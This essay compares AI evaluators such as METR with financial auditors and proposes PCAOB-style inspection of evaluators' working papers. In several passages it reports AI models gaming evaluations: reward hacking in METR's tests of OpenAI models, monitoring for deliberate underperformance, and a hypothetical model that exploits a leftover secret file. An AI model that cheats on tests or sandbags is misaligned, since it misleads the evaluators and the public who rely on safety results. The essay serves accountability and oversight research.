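# Inspection of AI evaluators' working papers on the model of audit regulation

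## AI evaluators, financial auditors and the origin of outside inspection

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests a model built by an outside company, called the developer, and reports on the result. Some evaluators are private and some belong to governments. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit funded by donations, is among the best known, and the UK government runs its own AI Security Institute. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model, often before the public can use it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes most of the work as giving a model questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. Developers consider the results when they decide whether to release a model and what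 safeguards to add.

In late September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, and evaluators still have no uniform rules, as NPR reported.

The public sees an AI evaluator's report, but outsiders don't see its working papers (the test results, notes and drafts behind the report). Financial auditing works the same way, except that since 2002 the United States has had the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regularly reads audit firms' working papers and publishes failures it finds. To judge whether this kind of inspection would suit AI evaluators, it helps to know how each kind of report is produced.

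### How an evaluator's report comes about

An engagement is one complete piece of work by an evaluator for one developer, ending in a report. Its stages are usually an access agreement, test design, test runs, scoring, drafting, the developer's review of the draft, and publication. A result can be omitted at any point after the first run.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is a good example because METR published a dated log of the work. The work built on METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that August, when METR first asked OpenAI a set of questions about the model whose answers it needed to trust its own measurements. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls these questions an "assurance checklist".

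METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it an early version of the model on November 4, a way to see the model's reasoning as it worked on November 5, and a second version on November 7. METR learned on November 11 that the second version was final, and on November 12 that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. That left about two days before METR sent OpenAI a draft on November 14. Unless the report clearly refers to the early version, its results come from tests run after the warning. The report excludes METR's earlier measurements of the second version and explains why.

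Two weeks is generous by the standards of the field. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, limited information and days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can often prompt the model and read its outputs but not examine its internal workings. If an evaluator never got to run a test, there is no result for anyone to omit, though the working papers might well show that the evaluator asked to run it.

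METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. To estimate the time horizon, METR has the model attempt many tasks with known or estimated human completion times, fits a logistic curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks from three collections, including 90 of the 189 in its HCAST collection of software tasks. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

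That estimate depends on which tasks are included. It rises to 3 hours 28 minutes without seven tasks that METR judged to be problematic. METR published both figures and noted that the same exclusion raises GPT-5's estimate by about as much. METR also left some questions out of scope, including the model's alignment, its potential for misuse, and whether it might sabotage work inside OpenAI. METR had examined the sabotage question for GPT-5.

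A run is one attempt by the model at one task, and a transcript is the full record of a run: the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. Transcripts contain most of the raw evidence, and evaluators first exercise judgement when they score the runs. Models sometimes "reward hack", or get a passing score by cheating. METR used an automated monitor, built on GPT-5, to check 385 runs for this. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff read those, decided that 14 were real cheating, and re-scored the 14 as failures. That lowered the time horizon from roughly 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the confidence interval from ten hours to six.

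About 4% of the runs lowered the headline figure by an hour. METR explained its treatment of them at length, and it looks reasonable, but readers cannot check the 14 cases in which METR found wrongdoing or the 13 it cleared. They also cannot check its findings on deliberate underperformance. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, the monitor flagged seven for signs of underperforming on purpose, and reviewers dismissed all seven as false positives.

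The time horizon METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. A report with only one of the figures could have been accurate and would still have misled readers.

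Evaluators leave most of their records out of the final report. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarises OpenAI's answers to the checklist in a short table. METR had received more detail than it published and believed the summary was accurate, but it had not independently verified what OpenAI told it.

METR has been unusually frank about what else a published report can leave out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies, it removed a number of details that supported its key claims and did not mark every removal in the text. It added that its work depends on good relations with the companies, that this had affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that in some cases it had refrained from making an unflattering claim. These admissions from the evaluator itself are the best evidence so far that the problem is real, but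 they don't show how much the missing claims mattered.

**The developer's review.** At the top of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". A footnote spells out what that meant:

- METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not extend to approving conclusions about safety or risk.
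- METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, nor any other change that it considered problematic.
- OpenAI would nevertheless have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information.

METR itself concluded that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It published nearly identical terms with the GPT-5.6 Sol report seven months later. The second of these points is a factual claim that someone could check by comparing the November 14 draft with the published text. The draft presumably still exists, but nobody outside the two organisations currently has a right to see it.

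The terms on which AI developers review evaluators' reports before publication vary a good deal from one engagement to another. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before publishing it on November 19. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent participants a draft a week ahead as notice, explicitly without asking for approval. In October 2026 Anthropic described three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second and third tiers, including METR in the third, don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public.

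Evaluators can still publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research and development, and wrote that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It published both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences between them. This is close to publishing part of its working papers, and METR did it voluntarily.

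### What a financial audit is

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines those statements against established standards and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. The purpose is to assure investors that they have good information about the business, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that studied AI accountability. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, recognises the accounting standards that companies follow, and the PCAOB sets the standards for auditing public companies.

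The audited company pays for its own audit. At a public company, a committee of the board hires the audit firm and agrees the fee. *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, an article by two board advisers in National Law Review, says the audit "costs a fortune". The people who rely on the audit are mostly investors who had no part in choosing the firm, and they and the company sometimes want different things.

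Investors see the auditor's opinion, which is short and follows a set form, but not the audit file. There are decent reasons to keep the file private. It holds the company's contracts, bank balances, legal disputes and forecasts, which rivals would want to see, and a company that expected publication would tell its auditor less. The profession's rules also require auditors to keep client information confidential. But investors can't tell a careful audit from a careless one by reading the opinion, because both end in the same words.

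### From peer review to the PCAOB

The US accounting profession long held that it could regulate itself. According to *In the Arena*, a PCAOB board member's speech to accounting academics, Congress published the Metcalf Report after the railroad company Penn Central failed in what was then the largest bankruptcy ever. The report expressed doubt that auditors were independent or able to regulate themselves, and recommended an independent body to set standards, review audits of public companies and publish reports on firms that fell short. John Biegler, the head of Price Waterhouse, also wanted reform, including periodic reviews of firms' work. The profession resisted, and Congress did not adopt the proposals.

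From 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own association, ran a peer review programme in which firms that audited public companies had another accounting firm review their quality control every three years. The reviewers read a sample of files, but they were competitors from the same small group of firms, and the profession funded the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the programme.

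Then the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, both after accounting fraud. Self-regulation had failed to detect or prevent it, as a former PCAOB board member wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is otherwise no friend of the PCAOB. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed documents relating to Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and the firm fell apart. (The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, because the judge had misdirected the jury. By then there was little left of the firm to save.)

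The shredding matters here because the value of a file review depends on what is in the files. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to keep their working papers for at least seven years, in enough detail to support the conclusions of the audit report. The Act also made it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation.

The same Act created the PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation under the SEC, which approves its rules, standards and budget. According to NTIA's summary, the PCAOB must register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect the firms, and investigate and discipline them. To keep the profession from running it, Congress let accountants hold only two of the five board seats and funded it through a fee on public companies and broker-dealers, as the PCAOB speech explains. Much of this matches the Metcalf design from a quarter of a century earlier.

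### The analogy and where it is weakest

In comments to NTIA, the audit firm PwC said that financial reporting offered "a valuable skeleton" for AI accountability, and other commenters suggested oversight boards like the PCAOB.

| Role | Financial audit | Frontier AI evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examiner | Audit firm | Evaluator |
| Subject | Audited company | Developer |
| Readers who rely on the report | Investors and the public | The public, governments, the developer's customers |
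| Inspector of the working papers | PCAOB | No counterpart |

One place where the audit model fits poorly is the report itself. An audit opinion is standardised and detailed rules govern how auditors reach it, so a PCAOB inspector can check a file against a rule and record a shortfall as a deficiency. An evaluator's report is a narrative whose form can change from one engagement to the next. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a headline time horizon, a forecast six months ahead and a long list of ways it could be wrong. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for the same developer, METR gave three numbers and endorsed none of them. An inspector would have much less to check such a report against. However, omission is a more serious criticism of an evaluator's report than of an audit opinion, because evaluators claim to recount roughly what they found along the way and nobody expects an audit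 opinion to do so.

The other weakness in the analogy is dependence. The law requires a public company to have an audit, so a company that dislikes its auditor must find another. There are roughly 1,500 firms under the PCAOB's oversight, by the Cato Institute article's count, though a handful of them audit most of the large companies. Evaluators are few, and they work where developers let them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for its evaluations, which makes it more independent in this respect than auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. But it does accept access to the models and free use of them, and it could do little pre-release work without them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters noted. A developer that feared what an inspector might find in an evaluator's file could stop giving the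 evaluator access and information, an option an audited company doesn't have.

Given those two differences, the question is whether a body with the power to read AI evaluators' working papers regularly, as the PCAOB reads auditors', could detect findings that mattered to a report's conclusions but were left out of the published version.

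## How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

The PCAOB inspects audit firms on a regular schedule and needs no complaint or suspicion to begin. The inspection section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *15 USC 7214*, requires a continuing programme to assess how well each firm complies with the Act, PCAOB and SEC rules, and professional standards. The PCAOB describes most of the steps in an inspection in its *2026 Inspection Procedures*. An invented example follows to illustrate them.

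Dunmore Pratt is an accounting firm that audits 140 public companies, one of which, Larkfield, makes kitchen appliances. In February 2026 Dunmore Pratt signed an opinion that Larkfield's financial statements for 2025 were sound. Its team had tested 60 sales from the last two weeks of December to check that they belonged to 2025. In four cases the goods had left the warehouse in January, so Larkfield should have counted the revenue in 2026. A junior auditor entered the four errors in a spreadsheet and noted that a manager would follow up. The file has nothing more about them, and nobody on the team estimated the total error before the firm signed. Larkfield recorded $60 million of sales in those two weeks, so if the sample was typical, about $4 million was in the wrong year.

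### Which firms and which audits

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 public companies, as Dunmore Pratt does. It inspects firms that audit 100 or fewer at least once every three calendar years, with a few exceptions. (The PCAOB calls public companies "issuers" because they issue securities.) It can change this schedule by rule if it finds that the change serves investors and the public interest. It can also conduct a special inspection at any time, on its own initiative or at the SEC's request.

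Over 1,600 firms worldwide had registered with the PCAOB by November 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Some do no work that the PCAOB inspects. In 2024 its staff inspected over 230 firms and reviewed over 900 engagements, about four per firm on average. Seventy-eight of the inspected firms were outside the United States, including some in mainland China and Hong Kong.

The inspectors choose which of Dunmore Pratt's audits to review and which areas of each audit to examine, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. They pick some audits at random and others because they look risky. Within an audit, they favour areas that are complex, significant, prone to serious misstatement, or a source of repeated deficiencies. They can also choose areas outside the accounts, such as whether the auditors were independent of the client. Under the U.S. Code, they may select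 an audit even if it is the subject of a lawsuit.

Because the PCAOB selects some audits at random, no audit team can be sure its file won't be inspected. Risk-based selection probably finds more problems per file inspected, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. That is a good reason to take seriously the PCAOB's warning that an inspection report is not "a balanced report card or overall rating tool".

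Inspectors review completed audits, usually the most recent ones. By the time they open the Larkfield file, investors have been relying on the audit opinion for months. An inspection can lead to a correction, but it can't stop the firm from issuing a bad opinion.

### From the working papers to the comment form

Suppose the inspectors choose Larkfield and decide to look at revenue. They read only the working papers for that area and interview the people who did the work. They find the spreadsheet and ask about the four errors. The manager remembers looking into them and deciding they were minor, but she can't point to a record of this. AS 1215, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, requires one.

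The inspectors then discuss the problem with Dunmore Pratt and may look at more documents. If they still think there is a deficiency, they send the firm a comment form, a written statement of the problem. The firm may reply in writing before the PCAOB considers whether the matter belongs in the inspection report. Inspectors therefore have at least two chances to learn that they have misread a file before anyone drafts a report.

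A firm can also go back and do the missing work. Dunmore Pratt tests another 200 December sales in July and concludes that the errors add up to about $500,000, too little to affect its opinion. If the total had been much larger, the firm might have told Larkfield's management that the financial statements needed to change, and taken steps to stop investors from relying on the old opinion. The inspectors may check a sample of these repairs, including those for deficiencies from earlier inspections.

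The inspectors can't go to Larkfield to find out when the goods left the warehouse. According to the PCAOB, they have only the information the auditor kept and whatever the company has disclosed publicly, with no direct access to its management or books. This is why the PCAOB often can't determine whether a company's financial statements are wrong, even when it is confident that the audit was inadequate.

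It also means that the inspectors know about the four errors only because a junior auditor recorded them in a spreadsheet and the firm kept it. Without the spreadsheet, they might have criticised the firm for doing too little testing of December sales, but they could not have known that the testing had found errors.

### What goes into each part of the report

The PCAOB sorts its criticisms into four categories. The examples in the table below come from the invented inspection of Dunmore Pratt, which covers several clients besides Larkfield.

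| Part | What it contains | Example | Does the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I.A | Deficiencies so significant that, in the PCAOB's view, the firm did not have sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it issued its audit report | Nobody resolved the four errors in Larkfield's December sales | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | An audit team failed to tell a client's audit committee something the standards required | Yes |
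| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence | A manager owned shares in a company whose audit she worked on | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system, or potential defects in it | Senior staff often approve files that contain unresolved errors | Only if the firm fails to satisfy the PCAOB within 12 months |

In Part I.A, "sufficient" refers to the amount of evidence and "appropriate" to its relevance and reliability. The audit opinion may cover the company's financial statements, its internal controls over financial reporting (the procedures it uses to keep its accounts accurate), or both.

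Larkfield belongs in Part I.A even though Dunmore Pratt's tests in July supported its opinion, because the firm didn't have that evidence when it signed in February. An audit can therefore have a Part I.A deficiency and a correct opinion. The PCAOB says that, except where the opinion was incorrect, a deficiency in the report does not necessarily mean that the company's financial statements contain a material misstatement. The firm may also have dealt with the problem before the report came out.

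Part I.B covers breaches, some of them fairly minor, that still left the firm with enough evidence for its opinion. Part I.C includes breaches that the PCAOB's inspectors found and breaches that the firm found through its own monitoring and reported to them. A firm that checks its staff's shareholdings carefully could therefore have more entries in Part I.C than a firm that does not.

None of these categories covers findings that an auditor recorded but left out of its published report. Larkfield is in Part I.A because four unresolved errors weakened the evidence for the opinion, not because the opinion omitted them. An inspector of AI evaluators could read files the way the PCAOB does, but would need a different test for what counts as a deficiency.

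Part II covers quality control across the whole firm. Inspectors base it partly on the deficiencies they found in individual audits, considering how serious and frequent the deficiencies were and what might have caused them. If they find unresolved errors in the files of three Dunmore Pratt audits, each led by a different partner, they will suspect the firm's review process more than any one team.

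They also examine the quality control system directly. The procedures vary from firm to firm, but the PCAOB lists five areas that its inspectors may consider:

- **Management.** Inspectors may interview the firm's leaders and read internal reports to see whether what they say and do shows a commitment to audit quality. Auditors call this "tone at the top".
- **Partners.** They may read a sample of partners' personnel files to find out whether the firm promotes and pays people for good auditing, as opposed to marketing.
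- **Clients.** They look at how the firm decides which clients to take on or keep, and whether its auditors responded to the risks it identified at that stage.
- **Foreign affiliates.** If Larkfield had a factory in Mexico, a Mexican firm in the same network might have audited it. Inspectors may check how the US team supervised and used that work.
- **Monitoring.** Audit firms inspect their own work too. PCAOB inspectors may compare their reading of an audit with the firm's internal review of the same audit, and may return to clients from earlier inspections to see whether the weak areas have improved.

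The comparison in the last item could be especially useful. If Dunmore Pratt's internal reviewers had read and passed the Larkfield file, the inspectors would have learned something about the reviewers that was relevant to the firm's other 139 clients.

The PCAOB tells readers not to infer a quality control problem from any deficiency or combination of deficiencies in Part I of an inspection report. The warning is reasonable as a statement of what the report establishes, but an investor who saw the same mistake in several audits would find it hard to heed.

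### How a firm can contest the findings

Dunmore Pratt has a right to review the draft inspection report and respond to it. The PCAOB can then revise the draft, do more inspection work, or leave the draft as it is. Whatever it decides, the U.S. Code requires it to attach the text of the firm's response to the final report, after removing information the firm reasonably identified as confidential.

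If the firm still disagrees, it can ask the SEC to review the matter. It can do this in two situations:

- The firm responded to particular items in the draft, and it disagrees with the PCAOB's assessment of them in the final report.
- The PCAOB has decided that the firm did not fix its quality control problems within 12 months, and the firm disagrees.

In either case, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. A firm that didn't respond to an item in the draft report seems to lose the chance to take that item to the SEC. The SEC's decision is final, because the statute rules out the usual appeal to the courts.

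This section of the statute gives all these rights to the audit firm. Larkfield has no right to see the draft, respond to it or ask for a review, even though the dispute is about the audit of its own sales. It may hear about the problem from Dunmore Pratt.

### What the public sees

The PCAOB publishes the final report on its website. The report names Dunmore Pratt on its cover but refers to Larkfield by a letter, say Issuer D, and gives its industry sector. The PCAOB leaves out the sector if it could reveal the company's identity. An investor in Larkfield who reads the report will learn that Dunmore Pratt signed an opinion on a manufacturer without enough evidence about revenue, but not that the manufacturer was Larkfield.

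This arrangement puts the public pressure on the auditor, whose work the PCAOB is judging, and protects the client's information. But investors can't find out whether a deficient audit was of a company they own shares in. In AI evaluation, it would be much harder to conceal the client's identity by replacing its name with a letter, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a description of a test would often identify the model.

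The firm's quality control problems get stronger protection. The PCAOB cannot publish a criticism in Part II if the firm addresses it to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report's date. If Dunmore Pratt's report is dated March 31, 2027, it has until March 31, 2028 to show that unresolved errors no longer get past its senior staff. If it fails, the PCAOB can publish that part of the report. The PCAOB encourages firms to discuss their plans with its inspection staff as early as possible in that period.

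The case for this rule is that it gives a firm a strong reason to fix the problem quickly and makes it less risky to be candid about its weaknesses. The case against it is that an investor can't tell a firm with no quality control problems from one that had serious problems and fixed them in the eleventh month. The PCAOB decides whether a fix is good enough, subject to SEC review if the firm objects, and outsiders can't check a decision in the firm's favour.

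Another section of the Act keeps most of the remaining material confidential. This section covers the documents and information that the PCAOB prepares or receives for an inspection, as well as its internal deliberations. Litigants can't obtain this material from the PCAOB through civil discovery, and the public can't get it from a federal agency through a freedom of information request. The protection would cover the comment forms and interview notes on Larkfield and the PCAOB's copies of the working papers. The SEC has access, and the PCAOB can share material with certain other regulators and law enforcement agencies. The PCAOB must also send a written report of each inspection to the SEC and the appropriate state regulators, along with any response letter from the firm.

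Confidentiality on this scale makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the inspectors, since investors can see neither the PCAOB's files nor the auditors'. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) tries to explain the largest firms' recent inspection results but concedes that, without access to the internal processes, any answer "must be speculative".

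The PCAOB acknowledges that it does not design an inspection to cover all of a firm's audits or every aspect of its quality control, or to identify every deficiency in the audits it does review. A published report therefore gives no assurance that the rest of the firm's work is free of problems. If the PCAOB had not sampled Larkfield, its report on Dunmore Pratt would not have mentioned the four errors.

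### Inspection, investigation and discipline

A deficiency in an inspection report reflects what the inspectors told the PCAOB's board, and the board has not determined that the firm did anything punishable. References to possible violations of the law are not conclusive findings of legal liability, because there has been no hearing.

Inspections can still lead to punishment. In each one, the PCAOB must identify anything the firm did, or failed to do, that may violate the Act, the rules, professional standards or the firm's own quality control policies. Where appropriate, it must report this to the SEC and state regulators, and open a formal investigation or take disciplinary action. Inspectors can refer a matter to the PCAOB's separate Division of Enforcement and Investigations. The PCAOB can issue a censure, require extra training, impose fines, bar individuals from audit work or revoke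 a firm's registration.

For Larkfield, the likely outcome is an entry in Part I.A and nothing more. But if the inspectors discovered that the manager had added a note about the four errors after learning that they had chosen the file, they would probably refer the matter, because the note would look like an attempt to deceive them.

*What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB divided its enforcement division into five specialised units in November 2026. One is called the Super Intelligence Unit, although the PCAOB has authority over auditors, not AI developers. Two months earlier, the PCAOB had won *Doe v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, a case in a federal district court in Washington that arose from separate disciplinary proceedings against two auditors. *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy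 Win* (Plotnick, 2026) describes the auditors only as anonymous.

### QC 1000 and the plan to change inspections

In 2026, inspectors still assess quality control against a standard called QC 20. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which ran the old peer review programme, developed it in the 1990s, before the PCAOB existed. The PCAOB's replacement, QC 1000, is due to take effect on December 15, 2026, a year late and in a weaker form than the PCAOB first adopted.

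QC 1000 requires an audit firm to identify the specific risks to the quality of its work and design responses to them. Dunmore Pratt, for example, might list "staff find errors and nobody follows up" as a risk, and respond with software that won't let a partner close a file while an error is open. Each firm must also evaluate its quality control system every year and report the result to the PCAOB, and senior people at the firm must certify the report, as the SEC explained when it approved the standard in September 2024.

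QC 1000 was originally due to take effect on December 15, 2025, and firms would have filed their first reports by November 30, 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed the standard by a year and kept the old one in force in the meantime. It said that some firms faced implementation problems that might be "insurmountable" without more time, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *PCAOB Delays Implementation Of QC 1000 Until December 2026* (2025). The postponement did not change the text of QC 1000, but on September 9, 2026 the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments. The SEC approved them on November 2, according to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

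Several of the amendments reduce what firms have to do:

- Registered firms that do no audits under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a quality control system.
- A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to check for similar deficiencies in others only if the first one left, or could have left, a conclusion without enough evidence or an overall conclusion that was inappropriate.
- A firm can count other safeguards against the same risk when it decides whether it has a quality control deficiency.
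- Firms must keep the records of their quality control system for five years instead of seven. (This is separate from the seven-year rule for audit working papers.)

The most contested amendment to QC 1000 removed a requirement for outside review. The original standard required firms that audit more than 100 public companies to have at least one independent person evaluate the firm's judgements about its own quality control. Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce objected, and some firms said they had trouble finding qualified people. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argued that the safeguard was weak because the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove them. Such a reviewer might avoid challenging the firm to preserve the relationship, as Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*.

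Logothetis's argument is a good one, but it also applies to auditors and AI evaluators, who depend in a similar way on the organisations they examine. If this dependence makes a reviewer unreliable, it strengthens the case for an inspector whom the reviewed organisation can't choose. Members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group drew a different lesson. Jeffrey Mahoney, who serves on the group, wrote that "some form of independent challenge is critical", and that the PCAOB had probably overstated the cost by using the pay of company directors as a benchmark. George Botic, a board member, would have preferred to keep the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 public companies. He doubted that the cost was a serious problem for firms of that size, but he voted for the amendments as a package, and the vote was unanimous.

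Logothetis also wants to change how the PCAOB inspects firms. The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) proposed focusing inspections on firms' quality control systems and using reviews of individual audits to "supplement and reinforce" that work. It also proposed revising how the PCAOB judges and reports on firms' fixes to quality control problems. Only Congress can remove the 12-month rule, because it is in the statute. The board approved a final plan on November 19, 2026, according to the PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026).

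It isn't clear whether inspectors will read more files or fewer as a result. Vien describes a plan to focus less on individual files. But in April Logothetis told an advisory group that inspectors should use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients and areas, and that this could lead the PCAOB to inspect more individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Both could be true if inspectors opened more files but read less of each.

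The PCAOB will have fewer people to inspect audit firms. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC under the second Trump administration has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required a substantial reduction in staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a proposal to abolish the PCAOB as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed it.

Concentrating on quality control is reasonable because inspectors can read only a few of Dunmore Pratt's 140 audits, whereas a better system for following up errors would improve all of them. But the inspectors found the four errors by opening the Larkfield file, and they might have missed them if they had only reviewed the system, because the firm may well have a procedure for following up errors that the Larkfield team ignored.

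## What an AI evaluator's working papers would contain

Inspectors could use the spreadsheet in the invented Larkfield audit only because someone had filled it in and kept it, and US auditors have rules about both. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* defines working papers as the written record of the basis for an auditor's conclusions. It sets out what they must contain, how long a firm must keep them and when it may no longer remove anything. In an appendix explaining the first version of these rules, *Auditing Standard No. 3* (2004), the PCAOB argued that inspections would be "difficult or impossible" without adequate documentation.

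No comparable rules bind AI evaluators. Most of the PCAOB's rules would suit them with small changes, but some would need to be stricter because an evaluator's evidence is easier to lose than an auditor's. A hypothetical evaluation helps show which ones.

### An evaluation of 200 runs

Marlowe, a developer, gave the evaluator Hollin three weeks with a model called Tern before release. Hollin wanted to know whether Tern could break into a company's network without human help. It built 40 simulated networks, each with a secret file to steal, and gave Tern five attempts of up to an hour at each, for a total of 200 runs. Before starting, Hollin wrote down that it would report a serious risk if Tern succeeded in at least 30% of the runs.

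A scorer (a program that checked whether Tern had submitted the contents of the secret file) passed 66 runs, or 33%. An automated monitor flagged 14 of the 66 as possible cheating, and two staff members read those 14. In ten of them, Tern had found a copy of the secret file that Hollin's engineers had left on the starting machine by mistake. Hollin re-scored those ten as failures, which left 56 successes, or 28%.

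Eight of the 200 runs crashed when the simulated network ran out of memory. Hollin reran them and counted only the second attempts, six of which succeeded.

In the second week Ines, an analyst, ran Tern on four of the networks, five times each, with a four-hour limit. It succeeded in 9 of the 20 runs, compared with 5 of 20 on the same networks with the one-hour limit.

On June 3 Hollin sent Marlowe a draft with a paragraph about the four-hour runs. Marlowe commented that 20 runs were too few to publish. Tomas, who led the evaluation, agreed and cut the paragraph over Ines's objection. In its June 12 report, Hollin wrote that Tern had succeeded in 28% of 200 runs, below the level Hollin had set for a serious risk.

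### The records in the file

Hollin reported on 200 runs, but its file should hold the records of all 228, including the eight that crashed and Ines's 20.

| Record | What it contains | Hollin's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task definitions | The instructions, the test environment and the correct answer for each task | The 40 networks, including the version with the stray copy of the secret file |
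| Prompts and settings | The text Hollin gave the model, the model version, its tools, its limits, and which safeguards were on | The one-hour limit, and the four-hour limit in Ines's runs |
| Transcripts | Everything the model received, wrote and did in each run | 228 transcripts |
| Scorer code and outputs | The program or model that grades runs, its verdict on each one, and any later change | 66 passes, 14 flags, and ten passes that became failures |
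| Excluded and restarted runs | A list of them, with reasons | The eight crashes |
| Analysis notebooks | The code and notes that turn scores into published figures | The calculation of 28% |
| Drafts | Earlier versions of the report, above all the one the developer saw | The June 3 draft |
| The developer's comments | Its requests for changes and the evaluator's replies | Marlowe's objection to the paragraph on four-hour runs |

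Under AS 1215, an auditor who checks 60 invoices doesn't have to copy them. She can record the invoice numbers, or the source and the rule she used to pick them, though she does need copies or abstracts of significant contracts. This works because the invoices stay in the client's books, where someone can look them up again. A transcript exists only because the evaluator ran the test, and any other copy is probably on the developer's servers. Hollin could rerun the task, but it would get a different transcript, and by then Marlowe might have withdrawn the version of Tern that Hollin tested. A standard for evaluators should therefore require them to keep the transcripts.

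### AS 1215 for evaluators

Paragraph .06A of AS 1215 requires an audit file to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The PCAOB adapted this test from the standard for US government audits, because auditors from the General Accounting Office had long reviewed files from audits in which they took no part. Some commenters on the proposal thought that only a partner with many years of experience could understand everything in an audit file. The PCAOB instead defined an experienced auditor as someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the client's industry.

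For Hollin, the equivalent reader is someone who has run AI evaluations, knows network security and has never spoken to anyone at Hollin. She should be able to work from the transcripts to the 28% figure. To do that, she needs to know which of the 228 runs counted and why, which version of the scorer Hollin used, and who decided that ten of the 14 flagged runs were cheating. She needs both kinds of experience, because someone who understands language models but not virology, for example, could follow the arithmetic of a biology evaluation without being able to tell whether the answers were dangerous.

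The reader should not need to ask Hollin what happened, either. If there are signs after the file closes that an auditor may not have done some piece of work, the auditor must show with persuasive evidence that it did, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. The PCAOB first proposed a tougher rule, based on California law, that would have presumed undocumented work had not been done unless the auditor could rebut the presumption. It dropped that wording after commenters worried about the effect on court cases, but kept the demand for other evidence. So if Hollin claimed that two people had read the 14 flagged runs, the file should contain their notes.

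Paragraph .12 requires the auditor to document significant findings, what it did about them and the basis for its conclusions. Its examples include disagreements about final conclusions on significant matters, either within the team or with others the team consulted. The auditor must record how the team resolved the disagreement, and a team member who still disagrees should document that too. Ines could therefore put a memo in the file, and Tomas could not remove it once the file had closed. An evaluator's version should also cover disagreements with the developer. Marlowe's comment led to the cut, but Marlowe was not a consultant to Hollin, so the audit rule would not cover a disagreement between them.

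Other items in that list also suit AI evaluations. For example, an auditor must record circumstances that made its procedures significantly difficult to carry out. An AI evaluator's entries could include the possible bug that METR learned about two days before it sent OpenAI its draft, or a test that the developer refused to allow.

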